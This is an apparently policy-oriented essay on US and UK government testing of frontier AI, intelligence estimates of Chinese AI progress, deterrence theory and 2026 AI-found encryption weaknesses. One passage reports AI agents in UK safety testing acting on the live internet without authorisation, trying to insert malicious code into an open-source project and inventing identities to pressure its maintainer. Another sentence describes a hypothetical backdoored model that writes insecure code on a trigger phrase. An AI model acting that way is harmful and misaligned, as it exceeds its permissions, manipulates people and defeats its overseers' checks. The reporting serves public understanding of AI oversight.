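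Good technical evidence does not help much if no one has to consult it. In the United States, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the Commerce Department's June directive led the company to take them offline. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the government's decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and concludes that the tests had little effect on it.

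### CAISI's bad year

In April, before the June order, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. Fall replaced him. In early May, the Office of the National Cyber Director was already discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

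Executive Order 14409 then gave NIST only a consulting role. Horizon notes that this surprised some people, because CAISI already had agreements with the main developers and experience testing their models.

A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

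The White House neither confirmed nor denied the pause. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

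CAISI still published some assessments during the pause. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both models are Chinese, so the pause may have applied only to reports on American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions. The White House has not said which.

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November officials had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others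 think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

In early December the center was publishing again, at least on methods. According to NIST, it was seeking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. It had also issued advice on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. Both could help other testers, but neither describes what a particular new model can do.

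### The case for the NSA and the case for a civilian lead

The NSA knows things about hacking that a civilian institute does not, because it learns from its own operations how foreign hackers work and which defenses stop them. Horizon describes the NSA's cyber staff as among the strongest in government. UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because the institute's simulations had no defenders. The NSA could model its tests on real defenses and keep those tests secret.

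However, a civilian institute could get some of this knowledge from security agencies. UK AISI works closely with the NCSC, and some CAISI staff could get clearances. But the NSA would still decide what to share with them, and it might be least willing to share the most useful details.

Secure facilities are another point in the NSA's favor, especially after the incident at UK AISI last summer. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet during test runs. They tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

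A milder warning had come in April, when UK AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. The agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) notes that the institute changed its testing rules after the summer incident. In October, the institute described new security measures and said more work remained.

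This is a serious objection to testing dangerous models on a poorly isolated network, but a weaker one to civilian testing. A civilian institute could use better facilities, either its own or those at the Energy Department's laboratories. UK AISI disclosed the incident within about a week, which allowed other testers to learn from it. An intelligence agency might have taken longer to disclose it.

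According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should oversee the evaluation work. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the reported pause. The company would benefit from this, since a good public test result would help it sell its models and CAISI cannot punish it for a bad one. But there are good reasons to agree with its position.

The first advantage of civilian institutes is that they can publish their findings. In a letter, Senator Budd's office praises the NSA's expertise but argues that open findings help researchers and companies build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Defenders also have little time to prepare. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so capabilities now limited to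 a few approved customers may soon be available for anyone to download.

Criminals and spies can use published scores to identify the model most worth stealing, which is an argument for secrecy. But once a model is on sale, any customer can discover roughly how good it is. Publishing a detailed solution to a hacking task is much more dangerous than publishing a success rate. UK AISI released Mythos Preview's scores, the number of attempts and the limits of the test, but no instructions for breaking into systems.

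A civilian tester may also be easier for foreigners to trust. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. If it finds a flaw in a program that a German bank uses, it may have a reason to keep the flaw secret, so the bank has reason to doubt the NSA's assurances about an American model. CAISI has tested models jointly with UK AISI, which has agreements with Germany and Australia.

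UK AISI kept its international partnerships under an interim director from GCHQ, which shows that foreign partners do not demand complete separation from intelligence agencies. Civilian status does not guarantee neutrality either. CAISI's instructions to secure American "dominance" of international standards and its informal channel to the White House could both worry a foreign customer.

The civilian side's strongest argument is probably that hacking is only one danger. The June order's benchmark covers only hacking, while both institutes also work on biology and chemistry. In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialized biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool achieves little. UK AISI also found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an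 effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, but Horizon notes that many experts doubt it.

Other agencies could cover these subjects, as the NSA's defenders might fairly reply. In 2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But dividing the work among agencies makes a coordinator more necessary, and the NSA is an odd choice to coordinate research on proteins.

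CISA, another civilian agency, could take over from CAISI, as it has much more experience of defending networks. But the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth, which could conflict with safety.

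### Dividing the work

The government can divide the work among agencies, and it already has a body for doing so, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce was still growing under CAISI's leadership in May 2026. The NSA's AI Security Center also reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations.

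Under a sensible split, each agency would test what it understands best, and a company would negotiate a single access agreement, with CAISI. CAISI's staff would run a broad set of unclassified tests and publish the scores, then arrange for the NSA to run its secret hacking tasks and for the Energy Department to test nuclear knowledge. The NSA could tell CAISI whether the model had crossed the threshold without revealing the tasks.

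The split would be difficult to manage when the results disagree. If CAISI published an unremarkable score while the NSA found that the same model could defeat a defense used by American banks, the public report would falsely reassure its readers. CAISI would at least need to state that its score covered only unclassified tests, and someone would need the authority to delay the report or add a warning to it. If the White House held that authority, the split would not solve the problem that began in June.

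Britain has a simpler version of this arrangement. UK AISI tests the models and publishes results, and the NCSC draws on an intelligence agency's knowledge to advise organizations on how to respond. UK AISI's record is good evidence that a civilian institute can carry out demanding cyber tests and publish useful results. This arrangement would be harder to run in Washington, where CAISI has far less money and officials can stop its reports without changing any law.

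Two proposals in Congress would address part of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Supporters tried to add more money in June, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft lost most of its Democratic support over a provision to override state AI laws.

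## How do intelligence agencies judge AI progress in other countries?

Foreign developers have no testing agreements with the NSA or CAISI, so American officials must infer what foreign models can do from the evidence they can collect. President Trump made this work a priority for the Director of National Intelligence in section 4(e) of NSPM-11. The memorandum requires the director to cover foreign AI "across the AI technology stack", which includes chips, servers, cloud services, data labeling, models, their security and finished applications. The State Department must then plan how to share the findings with allies.

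Trump did not say which layer of the stack should come first, and he set no deadline for the collection, although he gave most of the tasks around it 90 or 120 days. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, had already complained to his incoming administration that the agencies spent most of their effort on traditional threats. Its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* proposed moving some technology questions into the top two tiers of intelligence priorities. SCSP also said that private researchers were ahead of the agencies on Chinese chip production.

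### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest evidence to get is what foreign developers publish. A technical paper can show an analyst how a company trained a model and which problems its engineers found hard. But the company chooses what to release, and it may publish a method only after finding a better one. Patents take even longer to become public, because patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months. Counts of papers and patents are a poor guide to a country's ability, since people also write them to win promotions and subsidies.

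Chips are harder to hide than ideas, and analysts can roughly count a country's chips from factory output, customs records and company accounts. But official sales figures leave out smuggled chips, and a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad. Even a correct count can mislead. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service.

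Satellite images can reveal a new data center, and its cooling equipment and power lines give a rough idea of its size. The images cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Training a new model uses a lot of electricity, but so does answering questions from millions of people who use an existing one.

Analysts can also watch whom a company hires. Job advertisements may reveal a move into chip design, and a well-known researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project or become a manager. There are many companies to follow. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

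Intercepted communications and human sources can reveal things other methods mostly miss, such as the test scores of an unreleased model or what a government plans to do with it. But an engineer may exaggerate a result to impress a manager, who may exaggerate it again to a ministry, and an informant may know only one team's work. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than Western ones because the leading companies have close ties to a government that faces few restrictions on watching its own people.

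American companies collect some of this evidence themselves. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 industrial-scale attempts to copy its Claude models' abilities by sending them huge numbers of requests. Those requests may show what a rival is trying to learn. NSPM-11 calls for partnerships with willing companies to counter this kind of copying, and these partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats.

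Because every source can mislead, analysts look for agreement between sources that could not have copied each other. A satellite image and a smuggler's invoice that point to the same data center are stronger evidence than five news stories repeating one company's test scores. American intelligence standards require analysts to state separately how likely they think something is and how confident they are in the evidence. An analyst might judge that a company probably has a secret model better than its public one, but with low confidence because the claim came from only one informant.

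### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Open-weight models let analysts avoid much of this guesswork. In April 2026, CAISI tested one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). The table shows seven of the results alongside those of two American models.

| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
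|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
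| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Advanced high-school mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model gets an ability score, θ, and every task gets a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then computes the scores that best fit all the successes and failures.

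On CAISI's final scale, a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report, whereas CAISI committed to a set before seeing the results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

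DeepSeek V4 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. One would expect this gap if the model had seen some public tasks in training, or if its developers had tuned it for well-known tests. But it also scored well below Opus 4.6 on the hacking challenges, which are public, so memorized answers cannot explain the whole gap.

The eight-month estimate is less exact than it looks. The method assumes that tasks hard for one model are hard for all models, so it cannot represent a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking. CAISI also gave the five subjects equal weight, although for DeepSeek V4 the hacking and abstract reasoning scores each depended on a single test, and CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the challenges. A different test in either subject could have changed the estimated lag by months. Outsiders cannot easily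 check PortBench because CAISI has not released it.

The way testers run a model matters as well. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and computing limits, which is fair but may not show the best each can do. When it later tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt written by Z.ai. CAISI also compared only publicly released models, which left out Mythos Preview. The real American lead was therefore probably larger than the comparison showed, unless Chinese companies had equally good unreleased models.

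### Is China catching up?

CAISI has now tested enough Chinese models to show a rough trend. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, security and cost. NIST said Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, was the best Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The cost disadvantage had gone by April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

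The gap in ability then seemed to shrink. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

Measuring a lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. Mythos Preview came out after Opus 4.6 and before GLM-5.2, and was far better than either. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

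Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Gaps measured in percentages have a different problem, which is that they depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 was less than two percentage points behind Mythos Preview because both models answered nearly all the questions correctly.

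In July, NIST reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code. A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to KrASIA. Z.ai ran that test itself, but Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier, according to the research group Epoch AI (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

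These estimates differ by a few months, but together they are good evidence that the best downloadable Chinese models trail the best public American ones by well under a year. They are weaker evidence that the gap is closing steadily, because each new release on either side changes it.

Capability scores also don't measure how a model treats political subjects. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter that the center's latest evaluations had reportedly dropped the subject (Khanna (2026)). In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warned that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, a model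 could write sound code in every test and insecure code only when a particular phrase appears.

### Estimating a training run from its chips

Analysts cannot download a secret model, but they can estimate how much computing went into training it. Suppose that satellite images and purchase records point to a data center with 20,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the analyst assumes that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. If the training lasts 90 days, the total is:

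20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

That is about six times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the analyst would rarely know any of these numbers exactly. With 15,000 chips at 30% of their maximum speed for 60 days, the total would be about 2 × 10^25. With 30,000 chips at 50% for 120 days, it would be about 1.6 × 10^26, nearly seven times as much.

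Agencies can check estimates of the number of chips at a site against its electricity supply. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts. A site with a 10-megawatt connection could not run them all.

Even a perfect estimate of the computing used to train a model would not reveal what the model can do, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing. If engineers find a way to train a model with half the operations, a run of 6 × 10^25 operations will do what once took 1.2 × 10^26, and satellite images will not show the improvement.

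A developer can also save computing by training its model on the outputs of a better one, which engineers call distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did well on standard tests and much worse on exploits. This would make sense if American models answer ordinary questions but refuse to write attacks, since the copier would have few attacks to learn from. The explanation matters for forecasts because better protection of American models could slow Chinese progress that depends on copying, but not progress from original research.

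Developers can also improve a finished model. According to The Stack, Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training of GLM-5.2's base model. An analyst waiting for Z.ai to train a new base model would have missed one of the year's largest improvements in the hacking ability of Chinese models.

The estimate also leaves out the computing power used to run a model. A government with plenty of chips could run a model for longer, or run thousands of copies on different targets, without training a new one. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's token limit. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 only about a million tokens per hacking task, counted using CAISI's own weighting, so the model's score does not show the most a well-equipped agency could achieve with it.

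Developers can also withhold their models. According to NIST, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but kept back its trained parameters for two weeks. Nobody outside the company could download and test the model during that time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that once the parameters were public, the company would no longer control how people changed or used the model. A company that built a model only for the Chinese military might never publish it.

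### Can rivals see each other's progress?

Some strategists think states can watch each other well enough to prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this theory, a state that sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance sabotages the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centers. Neither state makes such a bid because each knows the other would respond this way.

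The threat works only if each side can tell when the other is getting close. So far, training the best models has taken large numbers of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled employees, and a state cannot easily hide all of them. Spies also have other sources of information. Arnold, who is skeptical of MAIM, concedes that security at American laboratories is "shockingly lax" and that China's open models make its progress easier to follow. Supporters can also argue that deterrence needs only enough information to make a cheater fear discovery. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognize the danger of mistakes and want states to develop ways to distinguish a threatening project from a data center that serves ordinary customers.

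Arnold argues that intelligence agencies still underestimate the difficulty of judging AI progress in other countries. Agencies that track chips, data centers and total computing power may miss a breakthrough in algorithms, model design or the efficient use of data. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025 and cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

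Fast progress would make this worse. If a laboratory could go from a promising result to a decisive advantage in days, a rival might not have time to collect the evidence, check it and agree on a response. Development may also spread across many companies and sites, so agencies would have to watch each one. The MAIM paper suggests that AI tools may help verify what rivals are doing once development needs less centralized computing, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

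Spying can also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Files stolen to learn how advanced a laboratory is can also help a laboratory in the spy's own country, so the victim cannot be sure why they were taken. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress. A rival that discovered the deception might then stop believing any reassuring evidence.

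A state that wrongly concludes its rival is close to superintelligence may attack a harmless data center and start a war. If it instead misses a real breakthrough, it may become permanently unable to defend itself against the rival.

Even a fairly good indicator would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 of a country's 100 large data centers contain a secret superintelligence project, and that an indicator, such as a particular pattern of power use, flags 90% of the real projects and 10% of the ordinary sites. On average it would flag 4.5 real projects and 9.5 ordinary sites, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. If a government had to either attack a flagged site or ignore it, attacking would make sense only if it considered missing a real project more than twice as bad as attacking an ordinary site.

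A government that expects permanent defeat if it misses a rival's AI breakthrough may attack on weak evidence. The rival may anticipate this and strike first. This is Arnold's strongest argument, because it requires only that observation be uncertain, not impossible. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could answer that a state can begin with a warning or a limited cyberattack, which makes a mistake less harmful. That helps if there is time for a warning to work.

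Arnold wants to keep MAIM but calls for more indicators, including talent, energy and new algorithms, and for clear thresholds for action. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a decisive advance will continue to need enormous and visible amounts of computing. The evidence from Chinese models gives some support to both sides. Testers have placed released models within a few months of their American rivals, which is good enough for decisions about export controls or how quickly banks should fix their software. A mistaken export control wastes money and annoys allies, but officials can reverse it. Nothing in the public tests suggests that governments could recognize a secret breakthrough reliably enough to justify bombing a data center.

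### Comparing both sides

Analysts who study Chinese AI cannot establish which country is ahead unless they know as much about American AI. Net assessment is meant to solve this problem by comparing the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. The Pentagon used the method during the Cold War to compare American and Soviet forces.

SCSP proposes regular net assessments of important technologies. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint judgments, would prepare the assessments with a new office for economic security and emerging technology. Both would draw on companies at home and in allied countries, and officials would brief Congress and the public once a year. The agencies would then use gaps in the assessments to decide what intelligence to collect next.

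For AI, this would mean looking well beyond models, at factors that CAISI's tests don't measure. China could have slightly weaker models than the United States but more electricity for data centers, or an army that adopted AI faster. A comparison might also show that the two countries depend on each other's work, for example if Chinese developers rely heavily on American outputs.

The assessors would need information from different agencies. Intelligence analysts know most about secret Chinese projects, while CAISI and the NSA's testers know more about unreleased American models, but agreements restrict what these testers may share. Someone would have to combine this information without giving an intelligence agency a general right to examine American companies' secrets or revealing the names of its spies to those companies.

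Publishing a net assessment would be difficult, though agencies already release some of their judgments. In April the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). A public net assessment could likewise give conclusions and levels of confidence and keep the sources in a classified annex. Even then, it would show China which of its projects the United States had failed to notice.

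An annual report is also too slow to keep up with AI models. UK AISI estimates that their hacking time horizons double in less than five months. The agencies could keep the annual report for slow-moving subjects such as chip factories and power supply, and update the comparison of models whenever a developer releases an important new model.

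## Have governments learned of dangerous capabilities in time?

In 2026 American officials learned of two dangerous new AI capabilities from the companies that had built the models. The first, in the spring, was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. The second was the ability of unreleased models to find weaknesses in the encryption that protects much of the internet. A warning comes in time if defenders can protect their systems before attackers get the same capability. That depends partly on how soon officials hear of the capability and how far attackers are behind the companies.

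### Mythos

Anthropic's staff were the first to know what Mythos could do, because they had trained and tested it. Officials learned about it from the company and through the access it chose to give them. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and the NSA and CAISI had access in April. If Anthropic had refused access, these agencies would have had to wait until they could use the model as customers, and Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organizations.

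The Treasury acted quickly. Bessent and Vance questioned the heads of technology companies before the release, and Bessent called in the heads of the largest American banks on the day of the announcement. UK AISI published its scores later, so the public case for alarm relied at first on Anthropic's own account. Some suspicion was reasonable, because a company has a commercial reason to describe its model as powerful.

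The scores supported most of what Anthropic had said, but skeptics could fairly point out that nobody was defending the simulated network. The tests justified urgent repairs at weakly defended organizations, but they did not show that Mythos could break into a major bank.

CISA, which advises the hospitals and utilities that are often the weakest defenders, did not have access to Mythos Preview in April. The rest of the government's response was also slower than the Treasury's. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after the announcement, and officials finished the testing framework about two months after that. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies said, in a statement the NSA posted, they had to "act swiftly to remain ahead".

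By the end of August anyone could download the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which by Z.ai's own account nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome. Attackers who could never have got Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview had waited less than five months for a model nearly as good on that test. A large bank can probably fix its worst flaws in that time, but a water company that has to shut down equipment to update its software may not.

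Officials had an earlier, general warning from UK AISI's February estimate of the trend in hacking ability, which implied that models would be much stronger by the summer. But even this warning came from models that companies had let the institute test.

### Encryption

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. To break RSA, one of the two most common systems, an attacker has to split a huge number into its two prime factors. To break the other, elliptic-curve cryptography, they have to work out how many times a point on a curve has been added to itself. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so since 2024 NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics.

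In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

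VandeHei reports that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public heard on 2 December, between ten weeks and five and a half months after those talks began in the summer. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. VandeHei writes that this warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

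Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA told those owners to list their vulnerable algorithms and build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly. The encryption in some equipment can never be changed, so an agency that buys the wrong hardware now may have to replace it later. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the guidance also listed cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some that websites commonly use.

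### How serious was the discovery?

Officials have not named the affected algorithms, so outside experts have had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but he warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

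Cryptographers call a system broken when someone finds an attack that takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is impractical. The best publicly known attack on the P-256 curve takes about 2^128 steps. A data center performing 8 × 10^18 steps a second would need more than a trillion years to complete it. That speed is generous to the attacker, because each step on a real curve takes many computer operations. If a model found a method that needed only 2^100 steps, a cryptographer would call the curve badly broken, but the same data center would still need about 5,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would need about 42 hours.

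A discovery anywhere in this range would fit the official description and explain why well-informed people reacted so differently. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and wrote, "Do not underestimate it" (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. British cyber security officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Other experts pointed out that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

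A warning can come too late even when the threat is years away, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. The NSA believes that adversaries are already doing this. Cryptographers often judge the danger by adding the number of years a message must stay secret to the number of years needed to replace the old encryption. If the total is greater than the number of years until an attacker can break that encryption, some messages will become readable too soon.

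For example, an embassy might need its messages to stay secret for ten years and take three years to replace its equipment. The last message it sends with the old equipment must stay secret until 13 years from now. If an attack becomes practical in eight years, it will expose that message and every message the embassy sends today. Defenders need more than a decade's warning to protect secrets like these, but for a password changed every month they need little more than the time it takes to replace the encryption.

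This makes the months of secrecy harder to defend. Publishing the mathematics in the summer would have helped attackers, but the December guidance left it out and still got organizations to act. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption several years from now, and now aim for the first half of 2027. Officials could perhaps have issued similar guidance earlier. In their defense, Trump had already ordered a faster transition in June, and a vague warning can also do harm. The December announcement set off a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, and Soghoian fears that companies will now rush their upgrades and take important systems offline by mistake.

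The warning was also vaguest from NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards and is where most people would look for help. It published only one short statement, late on 3 December, and did not link to it from its home page. Soghoian notes that the statement named no algorithms and seemed to address different research, which Anthropic had published on 30 November, on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers found that Anthropic's method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

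### Did the NSA ask companies to stop?

VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had done so. A Reuters report from the same day, in the version Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had practically stopped in November.

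On 8 December the NSA issued a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as wanting American technology to develop "at full speed with confidence". But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial covers technology in general, so the NSA could still have asked companies to stop one kind of research. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the agency did not immediately answer further questions.

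OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming government involvement when he called encryption a special case on a podcast and said that the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle "who sees what when". His remarks and the sources in two separate news reports make a government request likely, though its exact terms remain unknown. Anthropic published its research on the post-quantum standards during its reported pause, so the pause probably did not cover all cryptography, or did not stop the company from publishing finished work.

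The NSA is also considering permanent rules. According to Geo News, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to stop customers from using models to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

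A pause makes sense if the main danger is theft, because a thief cannot steal a method that nobody has worked out, but it makes less sense if other countries can find the method themselves. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

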